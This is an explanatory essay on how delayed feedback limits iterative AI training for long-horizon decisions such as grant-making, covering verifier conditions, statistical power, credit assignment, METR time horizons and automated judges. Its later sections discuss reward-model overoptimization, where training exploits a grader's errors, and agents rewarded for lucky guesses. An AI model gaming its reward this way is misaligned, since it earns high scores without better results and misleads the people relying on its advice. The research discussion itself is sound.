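# Delayed feedback and the limits of iterative AI improvement for long-horizon decisions

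## The improvement loop and what it needs

Feedback delay is the time between a decision and its outcome, meaning what the decision actually caused, not anyone's opinion of it. The delay matters in artificial intelligence because much of the recent progress comes from methods that repeat a cycle, sometimes millions of times, in which a model tries something, gets a score and changes a little. Scoring a piece of code or a mathematical proof can take seconds, but the outcome of a long-horizon decision, such as which research to fund or which policy to adopt, arrives only after months or years.

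AI systems have become so good at programming and mathematics that many people will want their advice on long-horizon decisions too. It is much less clear whether the same methods can make that advice good. For example, a foundation might make 40 grants a year and learn two years later whether each one succeeded. What would an AI adviser need to get steadily better at choosing those grants?

### One turn of the loop

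An improvement loop has three steps: a system makes an attempt, someone or something judges it, and the system changes in response. *The FIL Hypothesis* (Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) divides the cycle in the same way and adds that better algorithms and hardware can shorten the attempt and the change, but the time that judging takes depends mainly on the problem. For example, a faster chip does not make a two-year project finish sooner.

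Suppose a laboratory is training a model to write code, and the task is to write a function that converts dates from one calendar to another. The model writes eight versions. A test program runs each version on inputs with known correct answers and scores it 1 if every output is correct and 0 otherwise. Two versions pass, so the average score is 0.25. Each passing version is 0.75 above the average, and each failing version is 0.25 below it. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make code like the passing versions more likely and code like the failing versions less likely. If all eight had failed, every difference from the average would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the round. Scoring takes seconds, and the next task can start immediately.

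This is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat attempts that received high scores. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), a paper on training models for long tasks, gives the usual formal version. A model with adjustable parameters θ receives a task x and produces a run τ, the full sequence of its actions and what it observed after each. A fixed checking program assigns the run a reward R(x, τ) of 0 or 1. Training searches for the θ that maximizes the average R over all the training tasks. This formula does not include time and assumes that R is available when the run ends.

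In the grant example, an AI adviser reads the applications in spring 2027 and recommends 40, which the foundation funds. This attempt may take a few hours of computing, but the judgement comes in spring 2029. By then the foundation will have awarded the 2028 grants on the same untested advice, so the 2029 round is the first that can benefit from what was learned from the adviser's mistakes.

The adviser can at least make its advice easy to score by giving each application a probability of success. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the project succeeds and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails. Because the difference is squared, honest forecasts score best on average. If a project's true chance of success is 0.7, a forecast of q has an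 average score of 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is lowest when q is 0.7. Even then the average score is 0.21, because the outcome is still uncertain.

A computer can calculate a Brier score instantly once it has the outcome, but automatic scoring doesn't shorten the two-year wait for that outcome. *Future-as-Label* (2026), a paper on training models to forecast real events, similarly contrasts mathematics and programming, which give immediate feedback that an algorithm can check, with forecasts, which resolve after a long delay and outside the model's control.

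### A judge or a quick outcome

Repeated improvement needs either outcomes that arrive quickly or an automated judge, which is a program or model that scores attempts without waiting for their outcomes.

One of the two is enough because the middle step of the loop requires only a score that arrives soon and tends to be higher for better attempts. The training algorithm works the same way wherever the score comes from. A proof checker can confirm within seconds that a proof is valid, even if nobody finds a use for the theorem for fifty years. An online shop that tries two page layouts on its visitors has no program that can judge design, but it can count the sales by evening. The foundation has neither a reliable checker nor quick results. It could ask a second model to grade the adviser's recommendations, but whether that worked would depend on how often the grader is wrong and whether training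 exploits its errors.

How quickly feedback must arrive depends on how many turns the loop needs. Rozanov and colleagues list some well-known successes and how much practice each took. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go, used about 4.9 million games, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 about 5 million problems, and the theorem prover AlphaProof about 80 million. Each check took about a second or less. They estimate that judging code for graphics chips takes 2 to 30 minutes, and a real chemical synthesis takes between an hour and several weeks. The list gives an idea of how many turns the fast loops used, but a list of successes cannot prove that slow loops fail.

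The claim is that without a judge or a quick outcome, the adviser's own attempts at choosing grants will not make it better at choosing them. This covers only improvement by trying and correcting. A model may already give sensible advice on grants because of its training data, and skill trained on quick tasks may carry over to slow ones, though researchers dispute how far.

*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes a recent experiment that shows how much an improvement loop can do when results are easy to evaluate. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who now works independently, left an AI agent to work on the training code of a small language model for two days. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that sped up training. The same changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Karpathy concluded that a swarm of agents could improve any metric that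 is reasonably efficient to evaluate or has a more efficient proxy.

A proxy is anything people measure in place of the outcome that matters. The small model was a proxy for the larger one, and Karpathy could check it by training the larger one. If the foundation judged projects by how promising they look after six months, it would have to wait the full two years, probably several times over, to learn whether that proxy was any good. The tests in the programming example are also a proxy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that automatic checks, even where they exist, usually capture only a narrow notion of quality.

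### Conditions for a task that is easy to train on

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposed that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and broke "verifiable" into five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
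3. Scalable to verify: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem, beyond a bare right or wrong.

Karpathy gave a shorter list in November 2025, based on whether an AI can practise the task. The setting must be resettable, so that each attempt can start afresh; efficient, so that the model can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* reports that Karpathy contrasted this with older software, which easily automates whatever a programmer can specify. Wei's list does not include resetting, which can matter by itself. Dwarkesh Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) gives the difficulty of resetting as one reason for AI's slow progress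 at operating websites. It is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item, but a shop will block a thousand agents that practise the same purchase.

The first five rows below are Wei's conditions and the last three Karpathy's.

| Condition | Program tested in seconds | Grant judged after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes, once people agree on the tests | Partly; people can dispute what counts as success |
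| Fast to verify | Yes | No |
| Scalable to verify | Yes, thousands of runs side by side | Only 40 grants a year |
| Low noise | Mostly; tests miss some faults | No; luck sinks good projects and rescues weak ones |
| Continuous reward | Yes, if the score is the share of tests passed | Barely; one success or failure per grant |
| Resettable | Yes, each run gets a fresh copy | No; nobody can make the same grant twice from the same start |
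| Efficient | Yes | No |
| Rewardable | Yes, the test program does it | No; someone has to look at each project |

The foundation could improve some of the entries in the right-hand column by writing down in advance what success means, grading projects on a ten-point scale, or making more and smaller grants. These changes wouldn't fix speed or resetting, which follow from what a grant is.

Wei's law is a rule of thumb, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Wei notes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that nearly all the popular ones meet the first four conditions. But he also says that a benchmark that failed those conditions would struggle to become popular, so the record includes few hard-to-verify tasks that could show how well AI does on them. The argument rests instead on the mechanism, which is that easily verified tasks allow many rounds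 of training with plenty of information in each. Wei contrasts these tasks with proposing a novel diet, which anyone can do in a sentence but which would take years to check on a general population.

People can also make a task easier to verify by doing work beforehand. With an answer key, a computer can quickly mark answers to a hard competition problem, and with a good set of test cases it can do the same for code. This helps when somebody can establish the answers in advance, but nobody can do that for this year's grants.

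### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a loop that meets all five conditions. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. The user supplies an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and returns a number. A language model takes some of the better-scoring programs and writes altered versions of them. The evaluator scores the new versions, and the best become the parents of the next generation. Each turn changes the stock of programs, but the language model can stay the same.

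One of its problems, which Wei uses as the illustration, is to find the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of side 1. Everyone agrees that smaller is better. A computer can check a proposed packing almost instantly, and can check many in parallel. The measurement involves no randomness, and the size of the outer hexagon ranks any two answers. Georgiev and colleagues found that the ranking matters in practice. On a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, scoring each arrangement by the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than counting how many touched, presumably because a distance score also rewards near misses.

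Wei's "few seconds" limit is stricter than necessary. Most of these experiments evolved programs that search for a construction, each with a fixed search time, such as 100 seconds. Evaluations in AlphaEvolve can run for hours, which is practical because thousands of attempts are enough (its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions) and many can run at once.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a trial on more than 50 open mathematical problems, in which the system matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and improved on it in 20% of cases. The system also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports further results, including a model for electricity grids that now finds workable solutions to a power-flow problem over 88% of the time, up from 14%.

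Google DeepMind says the system can be applied to any problem whose solution is an algorithm that a computer can verify. Many problems don't meet that condition. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) names clinical medicine, ecosystems and social science among the fields that often lack a cheap, clear and low-noise evaluator, and a foundation may well make grants in any of them.

### Three things "long horizon" can mean

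Writers use "long horizon" to describe tasks that take a long time to complete, outcomes that arrive long after a decision, and effects that reach far into the future. It is easy to mistake progress on long tasks for progress on decisions with delayed outcomes.

In research on AI agents, meaning models that act through software over many steps, "long-horizon" usually refers to long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, is organised around how long a task they can carry out. Task length is awkward to measure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) measures it in steps, tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), clock time and several other quantities. It describes one run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which the only things that mattered were that the agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. Repeated errors can also make a task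 look longer, stretching twenty operations to eighty.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, avoids some of this by measuring tasks in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and a model's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on harder tasks with checkable answers.

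These figures measure task length, not feedback delay. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critique of the whole exercise, quotes METR's acknowledgement that every task in its original study could be scored automatically. METR's paper adds that realistic difficult tasks often need a person to grade them. Either task length or feedback delay can be long when the other is short. Rewriting a large program may take weeks, after which a test suite can judge the result within an hour. Reading a grant application takes a morning, but it takes two years to find out whether the assessment was right. A model may do a day's work well, with correct sums and references, and still never receive feedback on whether its advice was good.

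Another difficulty is that some effects reach far into the future. The foundation closes its file after two years, but a grant that helps start a new field may do good or harm for decades, with no date on which the outcome is complete. Some scientific theories have taken even longer to confirm. In *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, Patel recalls that ancient Athenians rejected Aristarchus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, because it implied that the stars would shift slightly in the sky over the year. They do, and Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel first measured this shift in 1838. Astronomers had accepted the theory long before that, for reasons that Patel doubts anyone could write into a training loop.

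John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) is an early statement of the view that some problems cannot be solved by trying something and correcting it. The essay is about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and uses leaded petrol as one example. Engines ran more smoothly on leaded petrol, and no laboratory trial would have exposed the damage, because a test had to run for decades at large scale to show anything. In effect, that test was run on the public. Wentworth argues from analogies like this one, without measurements, and grants that trying and correcting works well in most fields. The use of leaded petrol was eventually corrected, though very late, so the example is better evidence that delay lets harm build up before correction than that correction cannot work at all.

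Another example in the essay, which Wentworth takes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is harder to answer. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different arguments and see which ones succeed, but someone who wants to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for her has no such test, because the answer depends on what kind of society her election would help bring about. Bob's vote is quick to observe, but it would be a poor proxy for whether he had received good advice.

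## How delay, noise and scarce trials slow learning

If the foundation accepts the two-year wait and lets its adviser learn from real outcomes, the adviser will get few chances to improve, and luck will obscure much of what it could learn from each one. A late result also doesn't show which of several choices caused it, and by the time it arrives, both the world and the adviser may have changed. These problems differ in size and have different remedies, so it helps to calculate their effects separately.

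### Five revisions in ten years

The foundation can first revise its adviser in spring 2029, when the outcomes of the 2027 grants arrive. The outcomes of grants made with the revised version arrive in 2031. If each revision uses the outcomes of grants made with the previous version, the foundation can revise the adviser five times in ten years, in 2029, 2031, 2033, 2035 and 2037.

The foundation also makes grants in even years, so it could revise every spring from 2029. That would give nine revisions by 2037, but the foundation would in effect be running two parallel feedback loops, each as slow as the original. The 2030 revision would be based on results from the 2028 grants. The foundation made those grants on the original adviser's recommendations, so their results couldn't show whether the 2029 revision had helped.

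Suppose each revision closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the adviser and the best possible adviser. After five revisions, 59% of the original gap would remain (0.9⁵). If outcomes took one year instead of two, the same period would allow ten revisions, leaving 35%. Fifty revisions would leave about half a percent. Karpathy's agent tried 700 changes in two days, but with a two-year wait after each one, they would take 1,400 years.

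The foundation could try several changes at once on different grants, but it would then have fewer grants for judging each one, and 40 a year is already few.

### Telling a better policy from a lucky one

A policy here is any rule for choosing grants, such as "follow the old adviser" or "follow the revised one". If 50% of grants succeed under the old policy and 55% under the new one, how many grants would the foundation have to make before it could tell that the new one is better?

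Statisticians usually design such a comparison to have only a 5% chance of finding a difference when the policies are equally good (5% significance) and an 80% chance of finding one when the difference is real (80% power).

Each outcome is 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. An outcome with success probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the old policy and 0.2475 for the new one. If the foundation makes n grants under each policy, the difference between the two observed success rates has a variance of 0.4975/n. Its square root, √(0.4975/n), is the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance.

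For 5% significance, the observed difference has to be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, so that bad luck pulls the result back under it only 20% of the time. The true difference of 0.05 must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors:

0.05 = 2.8 × √(0.4975/n), so n = 2.8² × 0.4975 / 0.05² ≈ 1,560.

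The two policies together need 3,120 grants. At 40 grants a year that takes 78 years, and the last outcomes arrive two years later. A richer foundation that made all 3,120 grants at once would have its answer in two years. If each outcome arrived the day after its grant, the foundation making 40 grants a year would still need 78 years. Delay and a shortage of trials are therefore different obstacles, and more money reduces only the shortage.

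Larger differences are much easier to detect, because the number of grants needed falls with the square of the difference.

| Success rates | Grants needed per policy | Years at 40 grants a year, before adding the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 | 78 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 19 |
| 50% and 70% | 90 | 4.5 |

So the foundation could discover a very large improvement within a few years. But improvement loops tend to work by accumulating small gains. Karpathy's agent found 20 useful changes, which sped up training by an average of only about half a percent each. To detect a half-point rise in the success rate of grants, the foundation would need about 157,000 grants under each policy, which would take about 7,800 years.

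It could set a lower standard of proof and adopt whichever policy did better last time. With 20 grants under each policy, and true success rates of 50% and 55%, the worse policy would come out ahead about 32% of the time and tie another 12%. Revising on that evidence is better than choosing at random, but many of the revisions would be mistakes.

Asking advisers for probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose half the projects have a 55% chance of success and half have a 45% chance. One adviser knows which are which, and another answers 50% every time. If the foundation funds projects of both sorts, every outcome tests both advisers at once. But the better adviser's Brier score is lower by only 0.0025 on average, while luck moves the difference on any single project by about 0.05 either way. The same calculation as before gives about 3,100 grants in total, almost exactly the number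 needed to compare success rates.

### Which choice caused the result

Credit assignment means working out which of many earlier choices caused a later result. In the programming example, each version that passed its tests scored 0.75 above the average. The simplest training methods apply that 0.75 to everything the model wrote, including any useless lines. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in GRPO, a widely used method that spreads the final outcome evenly over all of an agent's actions and so can reinforce actions that did not contribute to it.

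With enough attempts, these mistakes cancel out, because a useless line appears in failures about as often as in successes. Runs with more steps need more attempts. Suppose a run has n steps, each of which independently raises or lowers the final score a little. To learn whether the third step helped, the algorithm has to detect its effect among the fluctuations caused by the other steps. The variance of those fluctuations grows in proportion to n, so ten times as many steps require about ten times as many attempts.

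The problem is much worse if every step has to go right. An agent may do the third step perfectly and still score 0 because of a mistake in the ninth, so the same good action gets different scores on different runs. Jiang and colleagues note that this variance can grow exponentially with the length of the run. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for a simple case in which each of n steps succeeds with probability p. The signal-to-noise ratio shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2), so the number of attempts needed grows in proportion to 1/pⁿ. When p is 0.9, ten steps multiply the attempts needed by about 3, fifty steps by about 194, and a hundred steps by about 38,000.

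A final score also rewards luck. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that lifts cups to find a hidden object. If it guesses after lifting two of the four cups without finding the object, it will be right half the time, and a correct guess gets the same score as lifting another cup to make sure. Sin and colleagues trained three models on final scores alone, and on average the models became less accurate than before training. Similarly, a reckless grant that happens to succeed would teach the foundation's adviser to be reckless.

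Their remedy was to score each decision to stop or continue using the simulator. Because the simulator contains the rules connecting the hidden object to what the agent sees, it can calculate the exact probability of each answer after every step, so the score doesn't depend on whether the guess was lucky. This method improved on the untrained models by 17.1% on average. A foundation can't copy it, because nobody can calculate a project's true chance of success from its application.

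#### Rewarding partial progress

Fu and colleagues propose a way to give credit before the end of an attempt. They list the intermediate results in a worked solution to each training problem. They then divide the model's attempt into segments, and a judge counts how many of those results the attempt has reached by the end of each segment. The reward for a segment is the increase in that count. If the model reaches the final answer by another route, it gets credit for every intermediate result it skipped, so it can never earn more by collecting intermediate results than by solving the problem.

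On artificial mathematics problems that needed at least 16 steps, ordinary training on the final answer raised a small model's success rate from 5.6% to 8.4%, while the new method raised it to 41.5%. With 24 steps, the two methods reached 9.1% and 19.1%. On easier 8-step problems, training on the final answer did slightly better. On real competition problems, the new method beat ordinary training by 2.5 percentage points in one 2025 contest and trailed it by the same amount in another. The new method seems to help most where final scores give the model almost nothing to learn from.

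The method needs a worked solution to every training problem and a judge that can recognise milestones as soon as the model reaches them. It also assumes that progress is never lost. This is reasonable in mathematics, where a lemma stays proved, but a research project can recruit an excellent team in its first year and lose it in the second. A project that nobody has carried out yet also has no worked solution. Fu and colleagues suggest that methods like theirs may eventually work in fields without automatic checks, because they require only a reference solution. The foundation could try using past successes as references, but a successful vaccine project is not a worked solution to a project on soil erosion.

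Another approach trains a second model, called a critic, to predict a run's outcome from any point in it. An action gets credit if it improves the predicted outcome. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested how well such critics work in a simulated household and a simulated online shop. They tried several next actions from the same point in a run and played each one out repeatedly to see which was best. The critics ranked actions less accurately the further those actions were from the final outcome, until the rankings were close to chance.

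Liu and colleagues improved results by up to 4.1 percentage points by having the critic also predict the probability of success, and by giving that prediction less weight when its Brier score was poor. But the critic still learns from finished runs, and the foundation gets only 40 finished runs a year. The foundation also couldn't check the critic the way Liu and colleagues did, because it can't return to the same moment in a real project. Simulated businesses with delayed effects would allow a similar check.

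An adviser that only recommends yes or no takes just one step per grant, so the exponential growth in attempts doesn't apply to it directly. The researchers who receive the money take the later steps, and for the adviser, their good and bad choices are part of the noise that makes 1,560 grants per policy necessary. If the foundation also let an AI system manage the projects, it would face both the noise and the exponential growth in attempts.

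### Effective horizon length

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated what it would cost to train AI capable of transforming the economy, and tried to account for slow feedback with a measure called the "effective horizon length". Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* defines this as the amount of data needed to determine whether a small change to an AI system makes it better or worse. Cotra expressed it in seconds of experience the system has to process.

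The computation needed for training is then the computation per second of experience, multiplied by the effective horizon length in seconds and by the number of samples the model needs, which increases with its size. A commenter on *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a post by a researcher at Epoch AI, roughly reconstructed Cotra's middle estimate as 10¹⁶ operations per second × 10⁵ seconds × 10¹⁴ samples, or 10³⁵ operations. The total would be 10³⁰ with a horizon of one second, and about 6 × 10³⁷ with a horizon of two years, or 63 million seconds. Cotra didn't know which horizon was right, so the estimate had short, medium and long versions. In the longest, a single data point covered several years.

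The Epoch researcher tried to make the idea more precise and concluded, with low confidence, that it is too hard to use for estimating training costs. Balancing a pole on one's hand gives feedback in less than a second, while running a company gives it over months or years, so their horizons could differ by a factor of up to 100 million. But people learning to run a company probably get much of their useful feedback far sooner. Similarly, developers can do most of a model's training on short tasks and only a little on long ones. If skill from the short tasks carries over, multiplying the whole training cost by the longest horizon would give far too high an estimate.

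The broader forecast has had mixed results. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports an analysis that found Cotra had underestimated the annual growth of effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. That error concerns the supply of computation, so it doesn't show whether the horizon length was a good measure of how much would be needed.

The recent growth in task length is a more relevant test. If longer tasks cost proportionally more to train on, progress should slow as the tasks get longer. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from earlier in 2026 on METR's measurements, estimated that the length of tasks models could complete (their time horizon) was growing about tenfold a year. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on computation. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues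 (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year.

In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, Goedecke offers some explanations. Training software contains mistakes that waste computation, and fixing one can save more computation than the longer tasks use up. Models also fail some long tasks because they lack persistence, which may take little computation to train. Goedecke mentions models that refused to write out the hundreds of moves in a puzzle, although they could easily write a program to do it. Goedecke admits that these explanations are guesses, and few people outside the laboratories could check them.

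METR's results are evidence against a simple link between task length and slow progress, but they aren't evidence about outcomes that arrive two years after the work. Cotra's formula doesn't capture that kind of delay well either, because it counts only the experience a model processes. An adviser that reads an application in a few minutes uses no computation while the foundation waits for the result, so those two years would add almost nothing to the formula's estimate.

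### New models and old results

Rapid AI progress creates another difficulty for the foundation. If the length of tasks that models can handle kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double 6.7 times in the two years before the outcomes arrived. The models available by then would handle tasks about 100 times as long as the adviser could when it made its recommendations.

The exact multiple is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis allowing for errors in the human working times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in those times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. A change of up to 10% in the doubling time would put two-year growth between 67-fold and 170-fold. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published the same day as METR's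 update, argues that such extrapolations are badly misleading about real work. It cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

Models become outdated quickly even if the critics are right. Suppose the foundation had taken advice on grants in December 2024 from OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models. METR estimated o1's time horizon at 40 minutes, Lee reports. The outcomes of those grants would be arriving now, when the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. Anthropic alone finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which summarises a METR investigation.

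The old outcomes would still be useful as training data, since they show what happened to particular projects regardless of who recommended them. They would be much weaker evidence about whether to trust the current adviser, because a newer model may be better at almost everything and still have a new fault in judging grants. The 78-year comparison also assumed that both policies would stay the same throughout, but no foundation would keep using a 2027 model for that long to finish an experiment.

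Conditions can also change before feedback arrives, so even an accurate outcome can be a poor guide to the next decision. A grant to transcribe an archive by hand might be a good choice in 2027, but making the same kind of grant in 2029 might waste money if software can read the handwriting by then.

When conditions change, collecting more data cannot fully solve the problem of noise. Suppose the new policy's advantage over the old one shifts by one percentage point a year, and the foundation estimates it by averaging several years of outcomes, with 20 grants a year under each policy. With one year of outcomes, luck alone gives a typical error of about 16 points. With seven years, the error from luck falls to 6 points, but the average grant in the sample is now five years old, which adds an error of 5 points. Because independent errors add as squares, the combined error is about 8 points.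 That is the smallest typical error the foundation can achieve with any length of record, and it is still larger than the 5-point difference it wants to detect.

### What delay costs in theory

Online learning theory, which studies decisions made one after another with feedback along the way, gives a more general account of why change matters so much. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, begin with web advertising, where a site has to choose adverts for new visitors before it knows whether earlier visitors have clicked. They measure how much reward is lost while learning by regret, which is the total reward the best single strategy would have earned over the whole period minus the total the learner earned. If the better of two policies would have produced 220 successes from 400 grants, and the foundation got 205 while working out which was better,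 its regret is 15.

The result is encouraging for stable settings, where each option's results are independent of one another and come from the same probabilities throughout. Regret with delay is then at most the regret without delay plus an extra amount. Each inferior option adds to that amount the reward lost by choosing it once, multiplied by the largest number of its results ever pending at one time.

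Suppose the foundation spreads its 40 grants evenly over the year, so that about 80 are awaiting results at any time. The worse policy produces 0.05 fewer successes per grant, so the delay causes at most 0.05 × 80 = 4 extra failures. This limit does not depend on how long the foundation continues.

The proof works by running an ordinary learning algorithm on stored results. Whenever the algorithm selects a policy, it takes the next stored result for that policy. If there isn't one, the foundation keeps using that policy until a result arrives. This is valid because the order of results doesn't matter in a stable world, so a grant from 2027 is as informative about a policy as one from 2035.

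In an adversarial setting, the theory assumes nothing about how outcomes arise, so the guarantee has to hold even if the world changes in the most unhelpful way possible. Old results may be misleading, and the method for stable settings no longer works. Joulani and colleagues instead run many copies of the learning algorithm. Each copy makes one decision and waits for its result before making another. If all the copies are waiting when a decision is due, the learner creates a new copy.

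With 80 results pending, the foundation would need 81 copies. It makes 400 grants in ten years, so each copy makes about five decisions, which matches the earlier figure of five revisions. If an algorithm's regret without delay is at most f(n) after n decisions, the limit with delay is 81 × f(n/81). For many algorithms f(n) grows roughly like √n, so the delay multiplies the limit by √81 = 9. A limit of 20 lost successes after 400 grants becomes 180, and a limit of 40 after 1,600 grants becomes 360. In a stable world, the delay would still add at most 4 lost successes.

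These figures are upper limits, so delay may do less harm than they suggest. Joulani and colleagues believe the contrast between the two settings is real, but they could point to matching lower limits only for learners that find out what every option would have earned. One of those proofs uses a world that stays the same for exactly as long as the delay and then changes, so each result arrives just as it stops being useful. The foundation never learns what its rejected applicants would have achieved, so the proof doesn't cover its situation. Researchers have since designed algorithms meant to do well in both stable and adversarial settings, and *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) cites several of them.

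Real grant-making probably falls between these extremes, since conditions change but no adversary chooses the changes to make the foundation fail. The theory also assumes a fixed list of options, whereas each new AI model is a new option with no results yet. A foundation that adopts the newest model every spring will never have outcomes from the model it is currently using as an adviser.

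## Replacing the outcome with an automated judge

The foundation could have an automated judge score the adviser's recommendations within seconds instead of waiting two years for outcomes. The adviser could then go through thousands of rounds of training before the next grant deadline. This training would raise its scores but might not improve its choice of grants.

### How to build a judge when no test exists

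One common method is to train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Suppose the foundation's staff read pairs of recommendations and mark the better one in each pair. A language model modified to output a single number scores both. If x is the first score minus the second, a standard formula gives the probability that the staff prefer the first as 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is 50% when x is 0 and 88% when x is 2. Training adjusts the reward model to give higher probabilities to the choices the staff made. After training on enough comparisons, it can score recommendations that nobody has read.

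The information in these scores comes from the staff's opinions and from what the language model had already learned from its training text. If the staff tend to prefer confident writing, the reward model will tend to give it higher scores.

A language model can also grade an answer against a rubric, a written list of things a good answer should do. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a strong model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question and label each criterion by importance. One of their scoring methods gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and those for avoiding common mistakes 0.9. The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

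A rubric for a recommendation on a soil erosion project might give credit for identifying the main technical risk (essential, weight 1.0), checking that the budget covers the fieldwork (important, 0.7), comparing the project with earlier trials (optional, 0.3) and not treating the applicant's hopes as results (a mistake to avoid, 0.9). A recommendation that meets every criterion except the comparison scores (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9)/2.9 = 0.90.

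Gunjal and colleagues also tested where the benefit comes from, this time letting the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall grade. They trained a small model in several ways and tested it on 1,000 medical conversations. The model scored 23.9% after training with a judge that had no rubric, 32.0% with rubrics written without reference answers, and 35.9% with rubrics based on reference answers. Rubrics written by people gave about the same result as the last group (34.8%). So dividing a judgement into smaller questions helps by itself, and basing those questions on a reference answer helps a little more.

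A model can even grade its own work. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) did this with research plans, the closest published case to the grant example. A language model read thousands of scientific papers and extracted from each a research goal and a rubric of ten items that a good plan should include. The model in training received only the goal and wrote a plan. A frozen copy of the same model, which also had the rubric, checked the plan item by item for faults such as vagueness, overlooked flaws or needless cost. The score was the share of items without faults.

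The two copies began with the same abilities, but the grader had information from a paper reporting the completed research. Machine learning experts then compared plans for 100 goals and preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. The trained model's plans received an average grade of 7.9 out of 10, against 7.3 for the original model's.

### Why a judge adds no news from the world

An automated test shows what a piece of code does by running it. A proof checker needs only the written proof, because that alone determines whether the proof is valid. But the success of a grant depends partly on events that haven't happened yet.

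Suppose two applications are equally good, but one project will fail because its lead scientist leaves in the second year. A judge that has only the applications has no reason to score them differently. Let A be the application, D everything the judge learned in training, S its score and Y the outcome. The judge calculates S from A and D, perhaps with some random variation, so P(Y | A, D, S) = P(Y | A, D). The score therefore adds no information about the outcome for anyone who already has A and D and can make full use of them.

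A judge can still be useful. The staff's comparisons may contain years of experience that the adviser lacks. No adviser makes full use of its existing knowledge, and a rubric can make it apply that knowledge consistently. Goel and colleagues suggest that their training may have worked this way, by drawing out abilities the model already had. But such training gives the adviser no information about whether last year's soil project worked.

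### Picking the highest score

Suppose a judge scores each project as its true value plus an error, where the value and the error are independent and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If the foundation picks the project with the highest score, how good will that project be?

The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average. The scores have a variance of 2, so the highest of 10 scores averages 1.54 × √2 ≈ 2.2. On average, true value and error contribute equally to a high score, so the project with the highest score has a true value of about 1.1. The highest-scoring of 1,000 projects has an average score of 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.6 and an average true value of about 2.3.

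*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that the fraction of a high score that is real equals the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the scores. If the true values had a variance of 1 and the errors a variance of 4, only a fifth of the score would be real, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates would score 7.2 but have a true value of 1.4.

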